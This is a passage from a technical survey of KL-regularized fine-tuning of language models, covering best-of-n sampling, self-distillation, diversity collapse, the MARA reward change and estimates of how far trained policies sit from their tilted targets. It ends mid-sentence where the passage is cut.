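In practice best-of-n often earns as much reward at a given KL as reinforcement learning does, or more. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, set out to explain this. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected reward among those within Δ nats of the reference. It is a tilted target for some β. Their closeness lemma concerns any other policy π within Δ nats whose expected reward is at most ε lower, and concludes that

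KL(π‖π*) ≤ ε/β.

This follows from the shortfall identity. The policy π has a KL penalty no larger than that of π*, so its shortfall in J is at most ε.

The lemma permits best-of-n to get most of the available reward while still differing from the optimal distribution. For example, when rewards are normally distributed, best-of-22 has a KL divergence of 2.14 nats from the reference model and raises the mean reward by 1.91 standard deviations. The largest possible gain at that KL is 2.07, so best-of-22 gets 92% of the available improvement, but it is still 0.33 nats from the optimum. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern with three outputs, where best-of-n and the tilted targets had nearly identical trade-off curves but could be very different distributions.

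Yang and colleagues then consider outputs of m tokens that the reference draws independently, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. They let n grow as exp(mδ), where δ is the permitted KL per token, and prove that

KL(π_n‖π*)/m → 0 as m → ∞.

The theorem shows that the distance per token vanishes, but it allows the total distance to grow with length. Any substantial change from the reference also requires an enormous n, such as e⁵⁰ for δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tokens. With n = 1,000 and the same length, both distributions are within 0.007 nats per token of the reference, so a small distance per token between them would be unsurprising.

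They also report that with random references and rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, the total KL between best-of-n and the optimum never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. Their rewards were the logarithms of a random distribution's probabilities. If those probabilities are drawn uniformly and rescaled, the rewards have almost exactly the exponential shape for which best-of-n and tilting coincide. The result may therefore not carry over to learned reward models.

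Tokens in real text depend on earlier tokens, and in October 2026 Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sources, in which each state depends on the previous one. A state can hold the last several tokens. The distance per token again goes to zero, provided the reward is a sum of terms for adjacent states. The extension removes the least realistic assumption about the reference but keeps a strong one about the reward. A penalty for repeated phrases fits that assumption, but a verifier that checks only the final answer does not.

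### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n requires n generations per answer, so developers train models to produce its output in one. Llama 2's developers, for example, fine-tuned on best-of-n samples. Maximum-likelihood training on such samples targets π_n. Under a binary reward, this differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning only in that best-of-n returns an answer even when every draw is wrong. In the 10% example, ideal imitation of best-of-22 therefore reaches 90% accuracy, with a distribution in the tilted family, while ideal rejection-sampling fine-tuning reaches 100%, with the filtered distribution. If the new model generates the next batch, the rounds compound, so two ideal rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

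For continuous rewards, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* treats best-of-n as the optimum of KL-regularized training with a reshaped reward. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the tilted target for the reward log u with β = 1/(n − 1), so any method that reaches tilted targets could also reach best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues note that several distillation methods rely on this kind of rank-based reward. A model trained this way should fail the slope test against the original reward even if training succeeds completely.

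### Self-distillation on sampled demonstrations

A newer method uses correct samples as hints for a teacher. The model writes several answers, and a copy of it sees one of the correct ones as a demonstration. The student then learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities on its own answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum for a teacher frozen at the reference, with an added KL penalty of weight β:

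π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( E[ log( π_ref(y|d)/π_ref(y) ) ] / (1 + β) ),

where the average runs over demonstrations d. The tilt has the usual exponential form, but the reward in it is how much more probable an answer becomes once the model has seen a demonstration. Wrong answers lose probability only as far as the demonstrations make them less likely.

Equally correct answers do not keep their relative probabilities either. Suppose two correct answers start at 8% and 2%, they appear in the demonstrations in the same proportions, and a demonstration of either answer makes it ten times as likely relative to the other. Their ratio starts at 4 to 1 and grows to about 16 to 1 at β = 0, or about 8 to 1 at β = 1.

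Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 actions and two rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β, while self-distillation collapsed to one at every β. Their formula alone cannot explain the collapse, because its tilt fades as β grows. But in the toy problem they built the teacher from the current student, so each shift toward the likelier region also shifted the next teacher.

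On four science question sets, self-distillation did better with one attempt and worse with sixteen:

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

More varied demonstrations from other models did not restore diversity in a path-finding task. A possible reason is that, by the formula, the optimum at β = 0 is the normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, so an answer loses much of its probability if the teacher gives it low probability after even a few of the demonstrations. The teacher in these runs also slowly followed the student, which the derivation leaves out, so the experiments do not show how much of the lost diversity is due to the optimum and how much to the moving teacher.

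## Limits of representation and distribution collapse in small models

The self-distillation experiments could not show how much of the lost variety was a property of the optimum and how much came from the training process. In a problem with a few dozen possible outputs, a researcher can separate the two by computing the optimum exactly, finding the best policy that a given network can express, and comparing both with the policy that training finds.

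### The target, one token at a time

A language model produces its distribution over answers through next-token probabilities, so we need the target in that form. For a partial answer x, let V(x) be the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference would complete it. For the empty string, V equals Z. Under the target, all the outputs that begin with x have a total probability of π_ref(x)·V(x)/Z, where π_ref(x) is the chance that the reference begins with x. Dividing the total for x followed by a token a by the total for x gives

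π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x)·V(xa)/V(x).

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) write the next-token probabilities of any weighted set of strings as a ratio of this kind. Over a whole answer, the factors multiply to exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the tilt needed to reach the target.

With a binary reward, V(x) = 1 − s + s·exp(1/β), where s is the reference's chance of finishing correctly from x. At β = 0.228, V is about 9 when s is 10% and 17 when s is 20%. An opening line that raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% is therefore 1.89 times as likely at the optimum as under the reference, while the filtered distribution makes it exactly twice as likely. A line that rules out success is about a ninth as likely at the optimum as under the reference.

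When rewards are graded and β is small, V depends on very rare continuations. Suppose that after one opening the reference always earns 0.95, and after another it earns 0.9 except for one continuation in a million, which earns 1. At β = 0.1 the target favours the first opening by a factor of about 1.6, but at β = 0.001 it favours the second by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵. A learner that samples from the reference would need around a million samples after the second opening to find the continuation that earns 1.

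### Why the ratio can be hard to compute

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider a verifier that rejects any text containing the token "bad". Blocking that token whenever it is about to appear and rescaling the other probabilities would make every text pass, but the distribution would be wrong. Suppose the reference uses two opening phrases equally often, and "bad" appears later in 80% of texts with the first opening and 20% of texts with the second. The filtered distribution gives the first opening a probability of 20%, but blocking the token leaves it at 50% because the block only takes effect after the opening is written. A similar shortcut for requiring the token "good" is to prevent the model from stopping until it has written it. This does little to make the model write the word early, and Kim and colleagues confirmed in an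 experiment that it approximates the filtered distribution poorly.

For some verifiers, no efficient network can do the required look-ahead unless P = NP. In the proof by Kim and colleagues, the reference model generates a logical formula followed by a guess at which of its variables are true, and the verifier quickly checks whether the guess satisfies the formula. A network that matched the filtered distribution exactly would give a formula positive probability only if some guess satisfies it, so running the network on the formula alone would determine whether a solution exists. This is the 3SAT problem, which no algorithm solves in polynomial time unless P = NP. Transformers compute each next-token distribution in polynomial time, so none can match the filtered distribution exactly.

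Lin and colleagues had proved a stronger version. Their result allows the parameters to take any values, even ones that no training could find, and requires only that the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, some distributions with easily computed scores have next-token probabilities that no such model can approximate to within any constant factor. This holds even among distributions that give every string nonzero probability, as the tilted target does.

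The difficulty can come from the model rather than the verifier. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, use a verifier that checks only length. Their model writes a random string of zeros and ones, then stops if the string satisfies a certain formula and otherwise writes one more token before stopping. The probability of the shorter length is the fraction of strings that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly is as hard as counting the formula's solutions. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love".

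How far such results apply at a positive β depends on β, because success rates far below exp(−1/β) hardly affect the target for a binary reward. That threshold is 1 in 81 at β = 0.228 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β requires the network to account for much rarer successes. Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables and a single solution, and the reference guesses at random. At β = 0.228, the solution raises V by a factor of less than 1 + 10⁻²⁹⁹, so a network that left it out would still give the formula almost exactly the right probability. The success rate starts to matter only when six or seven variables remain to be guessed, and by then trying every possibility is easy. At β = 0.001, exp(1/β) is about 2¹⁴⁴³ and the same solution raises V by a factor of about 2⁴⁴³.

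### What worst-case results leave open

These theorems show that there is some combination of reference and verifier for which no efficient network can represent the optimum. Ordinary mathematics questions may not involve such a combination. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked sets of strings cause this problem. They connect the question to the average difficulty of NP-complete problems, about which little is known.

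Exact conditioning is easy in some cases. If the verifier only requires a certain beginning, the reference model can start from that beginning and continue as usual. If the reference is an n-gram model, which looks at only the last few tokens, and a finite-state machine can check the rule, dynamic programming computes every V exactly. Pachet and Roy draw the boundary of tractability there. Exact conditioning is tractable with a bounded summary of the past, which a general language model lacks.

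Approximation also often takes little computation. If a partial answer succeeds 10% of the time, 900 sampled continuations estimate its success rate to within about 10% of its value. A network has to predict that rate in a single pass, without sampling, and only experiments can show how well real networks do this. Kim and colleagues accept that the fit will be imperfect, so they train an approximation and reject its remaining failures at inference time.

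Writing out intermediate reasoning also helps, but only partly. Lin and colleagues prove that a model that first writes hidden text can produce exactly the valid strings of any problem in NP, because it can, for instance, write a solution and then a formula that the solution satisfies. But a KL penalty on a reasoning model usually covers the reasoning too. The target is then a distribution over whole transcripts, and the probability it assigns to the first reasoning token still depends on success rates from that point on. So a model may give final answers in the right proportions and still not match the target distribution over transcripts.

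### When the target itself is concentrated

Even a network that can represent any distribution would collapse if its target were concentrated on a few outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings produce such targets. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two outputs by a factor of 10⁴³, so practically all the probability goes to the best-scoring output, even if the second-best is nearly as good.

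They trained small policies over 100 possible tokens to see whether this happens. In one example, the reward has two peaks. The lower peak has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the higher has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. Setting the two target probabilities equal gives

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

Above this value of β, the target gives more probability to the peak that is more likely under the reference, and below it, to the peak with more reward. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Both peaks keep substantial probability in the target only over a narrow range of β. The peak with more reward is 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.10, more than ten times as likely below about 0.06, and about 10¹⁰ times as likely at 0.01.

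These policies had one free parameter per token, so they could express their targets. The familiar claim that reverse KL fits one peak and forward KL covers them all comes from policies too limited to express their targets. GX-Chen and colleagues show this by fitting a two-peaked distribution in two ways. When they fit a single bell curve, minimizing reverse KL placed it on one peak, and minimizing forward KL spread it over both. When they gave each token its own free probability, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks.

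When all correct answers earn the same reward, the target distribution keeps the reference's proportions among them at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues still call the target unimodal if the reference strongly prefers one answer, because they want every good answer to be likely. That is a reasonable criticism of the objective, but it does not explain why a trained model would have less variety among its correct answers than the reference had. GX-Chen and colleagues go too far when they describe diversity collapse in general as the result of matching the target correctly.

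### Changing the reward with MARA

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks as the anchor z the good answer that the reference finds most likely. Every answer y with r(y) ≥ τ then gets the reward

r(z) + β·log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ),

and the rest keep their own. Putting this into the formula for the target cancels π_ref(y) and leaves every good answer with the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). Take the earlier question with correct answers at 8% and 2%, and β = 0.228. The rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to about 1.32, and the target gives each of the two about 47%.

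GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Without MARA, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both answers almost equally often and still learned the format.

The concentrated target cannot explain why the ordinary runs failed. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the reference's odds between them at every β. Some runs settled on 1 and others on 2, so they cannot all have reached that target. A representation gap is also an unlikely cause, because the network produced a mixture in the right format in the MARA runs. The remaining possible causes are an optimization gap and an error in the update rule. MARA may have helped by strengthening the pull back toward the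 middle, which is proportional to the policy's distance from the target in log-odds. If the reference favours 1 by 9 to 1 and the policy has drifted to 99 to 1, that distance is 2.4 for the ordinary target and 4.6 for MARA's.

The second test used open-ended chat prompts and a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They scored the answers with a different reward model and counted how many were functionally distinct.

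| Training | Reward in training | Reward from the other model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the other model's reward and 0.25 for the count. Only the forward-KL version is ahead of RLOO by about two standard errors, but the proof of equal weights is for the reverse-KL penalty. The untrained model's answers varied most in meaning, as measured by comparing their embeddings. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained chemical language models for drug discovery, MARA also found slightly more high-scoring molecules than a standard method.

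For text, MARA's exact optimum would be undesirable because it gives every accepted text the same probability, however unlikely that text is under the reference model. In the integer task, if the verifier checks only the format of the answer, nearly all accepted texts contain meaningless reasoning, because far more possible texts are nonsense than not. Without a length limit, no optimum would exist, since infinitely many texts cannot all have the same positive probability. MARA works in practice because the policy rarely samples texts with meaningless reasoning, so training stays far from the theoretical optimum.

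### A rule that a bigram policy cannot express

Dymetman isolates the representation gap using three-token texts that are valid when the first and last tokens match. The same texts also show how collapse develops as β falls. Three possible tokens (0, 1 and 2) give 27 sequences, nine of them valid. The reference has random, mildly uneven probabilities and conditions on both earlier tokens. The policy is a bigram model, which conditions only on the previous token, so it can match neither the filtered distribution nor even the reference.

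Dymetman maximized J with 8,000 steps of gradient ascent, computing every gradient by summing over all 27 sequences. Sampling noise therefore played no part.

| β | Entropy, nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
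| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Dymetman measures the distance to it by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. At small β, the policy ended about 0.67 away, while the closest bigram policy found by a separate search was 0.37 away. The forward KL from the filtered distribution reached 6.3 nats, although 1.0 was attainable. The pattern held with eight different random references. On average, at β = 0.02, the policies were right 99.6% of the time and were 0.70 from the filtered distribution, although 0.36 was attainable.

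Total variation can fail to show the start of a collapse. As β shrank, it fell at first because the policy was assigning less probability to wrong sequences, and it rose sharply only after β dropped below about 0.2. The forward KL rose throughout, since it increases as soon as a valid sequence becomes rare.

Dymetman's explanation builds on the earlier point that, at small β, the more accurate of two policies is closer to the target. A model can easily be accurate by concentrating on one valid sequence, which it only has to memorize, whereas matching the filtered distribution requires it to coordinate its choices at every branch. The bigram policies closest to the filtered distribution often produce invalid sequences, so they score low on J.

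The representation gap accounts for only part of the collapse. A bigram policy that always writes valid sequences can use only one per middle token, because with more it would sometimes mismatch the ends. It can therefore keep three sequences, in any proportions. The final distance of 0.67 implies that the filtered distribution gives 000 about 33%, and Dymetman reports that it gives 000, 111 and 222 about 51% together. A bigram policy that wrote only these three, in the reference's proportions, would be about 0.49 from the filtered distribution. It would also be roughly 0.4 nats closer to the tilted target than one that always writes 000, at any β, so its J would be higher.

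The policy at β = 0.2 is almost exactly this one. At β = 0.1 and below, gradient ascent found a policy that scores lower on the objective. So the network's limits explain the drop from nine valid sequences to three, but the further drop to one is an optimization failure. At β = 0.01, the missing 0.4 nats lower J by only about 0.004, so the error is easy to overlook.

### Collapse when the policy can express the target

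Dymetman also tried a policy that sees both earlier tokens and can therefore match the target exactly. The policy still collapsed when trained by exact gradient ascent from the reference with a small β. Early in training, the gain from producing a valid sequence is much larger than the penalty, so the policy quickly concentrates on whichever valid sequence is already likely, before the penalty has any noticeable effect. Starting instead from a policy trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

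The rule for plain gradient ascent on a table of probabilities shows why a warm start helps. On the question with correct answers at 8% and 2% and a single wrong answer, gradient ascent from the reference without the penalty reaches 99% accuracy with the two correct answers at a ratio of 88 to 1. If it starts instead from the tilted target for β = 0.228, where the correct answers have 72% and 18%, it reaches 99% at a ratio of 11 to 1. Neither run keeps the 4-to-1 ratio that the target requires, but the warm start reduces the distortion because most of it builds up while the policy is still often wrong, and the warm start applies the penalty during that period.

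This suggests starting with a large β and lowering it gradually, so that the policy follows the tilted targets toward the filtered distribution. The schedule cannot make a network express a target that it is unable to represent, but in the bigram case it might have kept three sequences instead of one.

### Does full support rule out collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write plausible reasoning errors and another to catch them, with a KL penalty on both. They argue in an appendix that the regularized optimum cannot collapse, because the reference model gives every output some probability, so the optimum must too. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) makes a milder claim about image generators, that the penalty mitigates mode collapse by limiting how much entropy the model can lose.

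The premise of the first argument is true. If rewards span a range R, the target gives each output at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, that factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and an output whose probability has fallen that far will never appear in practice. A policy can therefore give every output positive probability and still collapse to any degree a user could notice. Dymetman's policy gives all 27 sequences some probability but generates one of them 99.6% of the time. Any network that ends in a softmax also gives every sequence some probability.

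The argument also concerns only the optimum, π*. The existence of π* does not mean that any single set of weights achieves it or that gradient-based training will find it, a caution Juneja and colleagues give about the equilibrium of their training game.

The KL penalty limits entropy loss only loosely. If a policy scores at least as well as the reference on J, its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in reward divided by β. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses β = 0.01 for text-to-image generation, which gives a limit of 100 nats if rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence equal to −log of that answer's reference probability, so this limit allows total collapse onto any answer with a reference probability above e⁻¹⁰⁰. With β = 0.228 and a gain of 0.9, the limit is about 4 nats, which still allows collapse onto an answer with a reference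 probability of 8%.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes produce the same symptom, a model that is accurate and repetitive, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | Effect of a better optimizer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | none in particular, since varied and collapsed policies score equally | repeat the run with a penalty and with other random seeds |
| Concentrated target | a more complete collapse | compare the policy's log-ratios with those computed from the reward and the reference |
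| Representation gap | no cure | fit the same network to samples from the target |
| Optimization gap | more variety | look for a policy with a higher J in the same network |

The check for a concentrated target is the easiest to run, because the ratio tests described at the start need only a handful of answers to one prompt. If the policy passes them, training has worked, and a developer who wants more variety has to change β, the reward or the reference. If the probability ratio between two equally rewarded answers has moved away from its value under the reference, the target is not the cause of the lost variety.

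With a binary reward, a developer can look for a representation gap by giving a fresh copy of the network one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In a toy problem, any misfit that remains after full training measures the gap. In a large model, the misfit may also come from too little data or training, so it only suggests a gap. A good fit is stronger evidence, because it shows that the network can express something close to the target.

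The fitted copy can also reveal an optimization gap. If its J is higher than that of the policy from reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning did not find the best policy available. At small β the difference in J may be too small to measure directly, so it is easier to compare two policies with the same accuracy by their KL from the reference. The one with the smaller KL is closer to the target. A lower J for the copy does not rule out a gap. In the bigram model at small β, the best fit to the filtered distribution has a lower J than the collapsed policy, but a third policy has a higher J than both. Runs from several starting points, including warm starts at a larger β, can find such a policy when the fitted copy does not.

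## Measured distance to the target in trained language models

Dymetman could compute Z and every distance to the target exactly because there were only 27 possible sequences. A model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible outputs, so its distance to the target has to be estimated from samples. Researchers have published such estimates only for small models or very short answers.

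### What has to be estimated

Substituting the formula for π* into the two KL divergences gives

KL(π_θ‖π*) = E_θ[ log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ] + log Z,

KL(π*‖π_θ) = E_*[ log( π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) ) + r(y)/β ] − log Z,

where E_θ averages over answers from the trained policy and E_* over answers from the target. The first average is easy to estimate, because anyone with both models and the reward function can sample answers and score them. The second requires samples from the target itself. Both divergences require log Z.

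Log Z cancels in the difference between two policies' reverse KL divergences from the same target, so we can tell which policy is closer without knowing how far away either one is. It also cancels in the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between a single policy and the target, but computing that sum still requires samples from the target.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) improves the estimate of the KL from the reference, which is part of the first average. Its estimator replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. It is still unbiased, its variance is never higher than the standard estimator's, and it needs no extra passes through the models. It gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared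 on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. This replacement does not work for the distance to π*, because the target's next-token probabilities depend on how well the reference would finish from each point.

### How many samples log Z takes

Importance sampling estimates Z by drawing answers from a proposal q and averaging the weights

w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(π*‖q)) samples, provided the log-weights vary little around their mean under the target. With many fewer samples the estimate is usually far too low, and with many more it is accurate. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error bound from this theorem that scales as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many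 samples.

If the rewards of the reference's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target is 1/(2β²) nats from the reference. At β = 0.5 that is 2 nats, and a few dozen samples give a rough estimate of log Z. At β = 0.1 it is 50 nats, which requires about 5 × 10²¹ samples. With only 1,000 samples, the estimate of log Z would typically be near 26 instead of the true 50, which would understate the reverse KL by about 24 nats. The samples alone would not be enough to detect this error, and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance of the observed weights.

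Using the trained policy as the proposal helps only if it is already close to the target. Suppose a policy always gives the same one of ten equally good answers. Every sample has the same weight, so the estimate of log Z looks perfectly precise, but it is too low by log 10. The estimated reverse KL is therefore zero, when the true value is about 2.3 nats. Some training methods estimate log Z this way. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), for example, approximates it for each prompt from a group of the current policy's own answers. That may be good enough for training, but a collapsed policy measured this way would appear to match the target exactly.

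### Bounding log Z from both sides

The remedy is to find an upper bound as well. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, obtain one from a single exact sample of the target. The idea is easiest to see with one weight at a time:

E_q[log w] = log Z − KL(q‖π*) and E_*[log w] = log Z + KL(π*‖q).

Averaging log w over the proposal gives a lower bound, and averaging it over the target gives an upper bound. Replacing w with the mean of K weights tightens both bounds. For the lower bound, all K answers come from the proposal. For the upper bound, one comes from the target and K − 1 from the proposal.

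In the worked example where the reference is right 10% of the time and β = 0.228, log Z is 2.20. With the reference as the proposal, the lower and upper bounds on log Z are 0.44 and 3.95 for K = 1, 1.63 and 2.57 for K = 10, and 2.16 and 2.23 for K = 100.

Sequential Monte Carlo makes the bounds tighter for a given K when the target is far from the proposal. It writes K texts in parallel, one token at a time. A learned "twist" function ψ estimates V, the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference would finish a partial text x. After each new token a, the text gets the weight

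( π_ref(a|x)/q(a|x) )·ψ(xa)/ψ(x),

and the procedure resamples the K texts in proportion to these weights, much as Agentic Monte Carlo resamples an agent's runs. The last step uses the true exp(r/β) in place of ψ. Multiplying together the mean weights of all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twists are poor, although poor twists make it noisy. The upper bound comes from the same procedure with an exact target sample among the K texts, which always survives resampling.

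Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the gain on a rare event. They used a model that writes children's stories and targeted ten-token openings that a classifier scores as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one, and importance sampling from the reference model generally produced none. Proposals built from the learned twists gave tight bounds with a small fraction of the samples.

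The main restriction is that the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. Rejection sampling can provide one when the target is mild. When Zhao and colleagues sharpened the target to the equivalent of β = 0.1, where rejection sampling may accept almost no samples, they had no exact samples and therefore no upper bound.

### The 2024 measurements

Zhao and colleagues then measured how close PPO and the distributional policy gradient (DPG) came to their targets in three tasks, all with β = 1 and a log-probability as the reward:

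- **Toxic stories.** A 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories continues "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens, and the reward is the log of the probability that a classifier calls the text toxic.
- **Bad reviews.** GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the reward is the log-probability of a one-star rating.
- **Infilling.** The story model writes 15 tokens that have to lead into ten given tokens, and the reward is the log-probability that the reference assigns to those ten. The results are averages over 2,000 different endings.

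For the first two tasks, each estimate of log Z used 500 samples, each average used 2,000 answers, and the exact target samples came from rejection sampling. The table gives distances in nats, with 95% intervals over five training runs. The last row shows a policy that multiplies the reference's next-token probabilities by twists learned with the paper's own contrastive method.

| Method | Toxic stories, reverse / forward | Reviews, reverse / forward | Infilling, reverse / forward |
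|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 / 1.32 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.31 / 0.87 ± 0.20 | 19.4 ± 0.4 / 14.1 ± 0.5 |
| DPG | 1.09 ± 0.05 / 1.12 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 / 0.57 ± 0.01 | 13.3 ± 0.4 / 4.9 ± 0.03 |
| Learned twists | 1.11 ± 0.05 / 1.07 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.03 / 0.47 ± 0.01 | 23.9 ± 0.3 / 8.9 ± 0.05 |

No method reached its target. On the toxic stories, PPO was closest in reverse KL, the divergence it minimizes, and the two methods that minimize a forward KL were closer than PPO in forward KL. Zhao and colleagues read this as agreement with theory. But PPO's reverse KL was only 0.11 nats lower than DPG's, and the estimates may be off by up to 0.1 nats. On the other two tasks, PPO was further from the target than DPG in both forward and reverse KL.

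PPO's distance on those tasks is at least partly an optimization gap. All the methods trained the same kind of network, whose output they added to the reference's log-probabilities. The learned twists got within 0.55 nats of the review target with such a network, so roughly half of PPO's 1.04 nats did not come from the network's limits, although PPO's results varied a lot between runs. By the same reasoning, at least 6 of its 19.4 nats on infilling were avoidable. The choice of network also mattered, since a single linear layer that Zhao and colleagues trained on top of the frozen model ended further from the target than larger networks did.

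The infilling comparison somewhat favors DPG, which trained on exact samples from the target, while PPO trained only on its own samples. Exact samples are easy to get in this task because, when the reference model generates a text, the tokens before the last ten are an exact sample from the target for that ending. Text length does not explain the difference. With only two tokens to fill in, PPO still ended 0.52 nats from the target in reverse KL and 1.09 in forward KL, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for DPG.

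An inconsistency suggests some caution about the absolute numbers. The main results put DPG 1.09 nats from the toxicity target in reverse KL, but an appendix reports 2.35 nats for what the text describes as the same experiment, using approximate target samples. Training on exact samples instead reduced the appendix figure to 1.51 nats.

These models were small even for 2024, and the conditions were about as favourable to measurement as they could be. A distance of 1 nat over 20 tokens is 0.05 nats per token, and at that rate a 1,000-token answer would be 50 nats from its target. The targets were also mild, since β = 1 with a log-probability as the reward counts the classifier's evidence only once. The same setting made it possible to estimate log Z. For infilling, Zhao and colleagues used DPG's policy as the proposal. Under the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, its forward KL of 4.9 requires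 about 130 samples, well under the 500 they drew. PPO's policy would have required more than a million.

### Measurements since 2024

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (November 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test on a current model. The experimenters trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in a plan, either one of seven safety tests or one of four steps in a physics problem, in an answer of at most 32 tokens. Each option had a fixed reward that the prompt did not show. They then counted how often the model chose each option, regardless of wording, in 4,096 samples per starting point. With so few options, the target distribution over them is easy to compute.

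The update rule was close to the correct one, with K1 in the reward and no division by a standard deviation. Training ran for eight rounds of four steps each, with a penalty weight of 0.375. Each round used the model at its start as the new reference, so if every round reached its optimum, m rounds would be equivalent to a single tilt with β = 0.375/m.

The model moved toward the optimum but did not reach it. The best-fitting β was 3.04 times the nominal value for the safety tests and 3.45 times for the physics steps. After eight rounds, an option with a reward 0.3 higher than another should have gained a factor of about 600 in relative odds, but at the fitted β for the safety tests it gained a factor of about 8. When the experimenters increased the product of the learning rate and the number of steps eightfold, the fitted β came close to the nominal value. It was also close under the default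 schedule when the penalty weight was 1.5 or more, which is expected if convergence is faster at a larger β. Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete optimization.

To reach the target, a model needs both the right β and changes in probability that follow the shape of a tilt. With the fitted β, the formula's predicted changes in each option's probability had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 with the measured changes. The lower correlation leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. Counting error is unlikely to account for much of that, since it is at most 0.008 for any one probability. This comparison covers only the choice of option. The full distance to the target is the distance between the distributions over options plus the average distance within each option, so a model could match the option probabilities perfectly and still miss the target because it had changed how it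 words its answers.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then computed the exact total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and RLOO cut this probability quickly but then made little further progress, because the policy had almost stopped producing the completions that needed correcting. Their own method, which deliberately samples bad outputs, kept lowering the probability throughout, though average reward was nearly identical for all the methods. The experiment had no KL penalty and so no tilted target, but with a penalty, the same shortage of samples should leave the worst answers more probable than they are under the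 target.

Nobody appears to have published a value for either KL divergence to the target for a large model that writes long answers.

### A shortcut for binary rewards

For models trained with verifiers, the lack of measurements is somewhat surprising, because there log Z depends on a single unknown. Kim and colleagues rely on this for the filtered distribution, where the unknown is the reference's acceptance rate. At a positive β, Z is 1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(1/β), where p₀ is the reference's success rate on the question. If p is the trained policy's success rate, then

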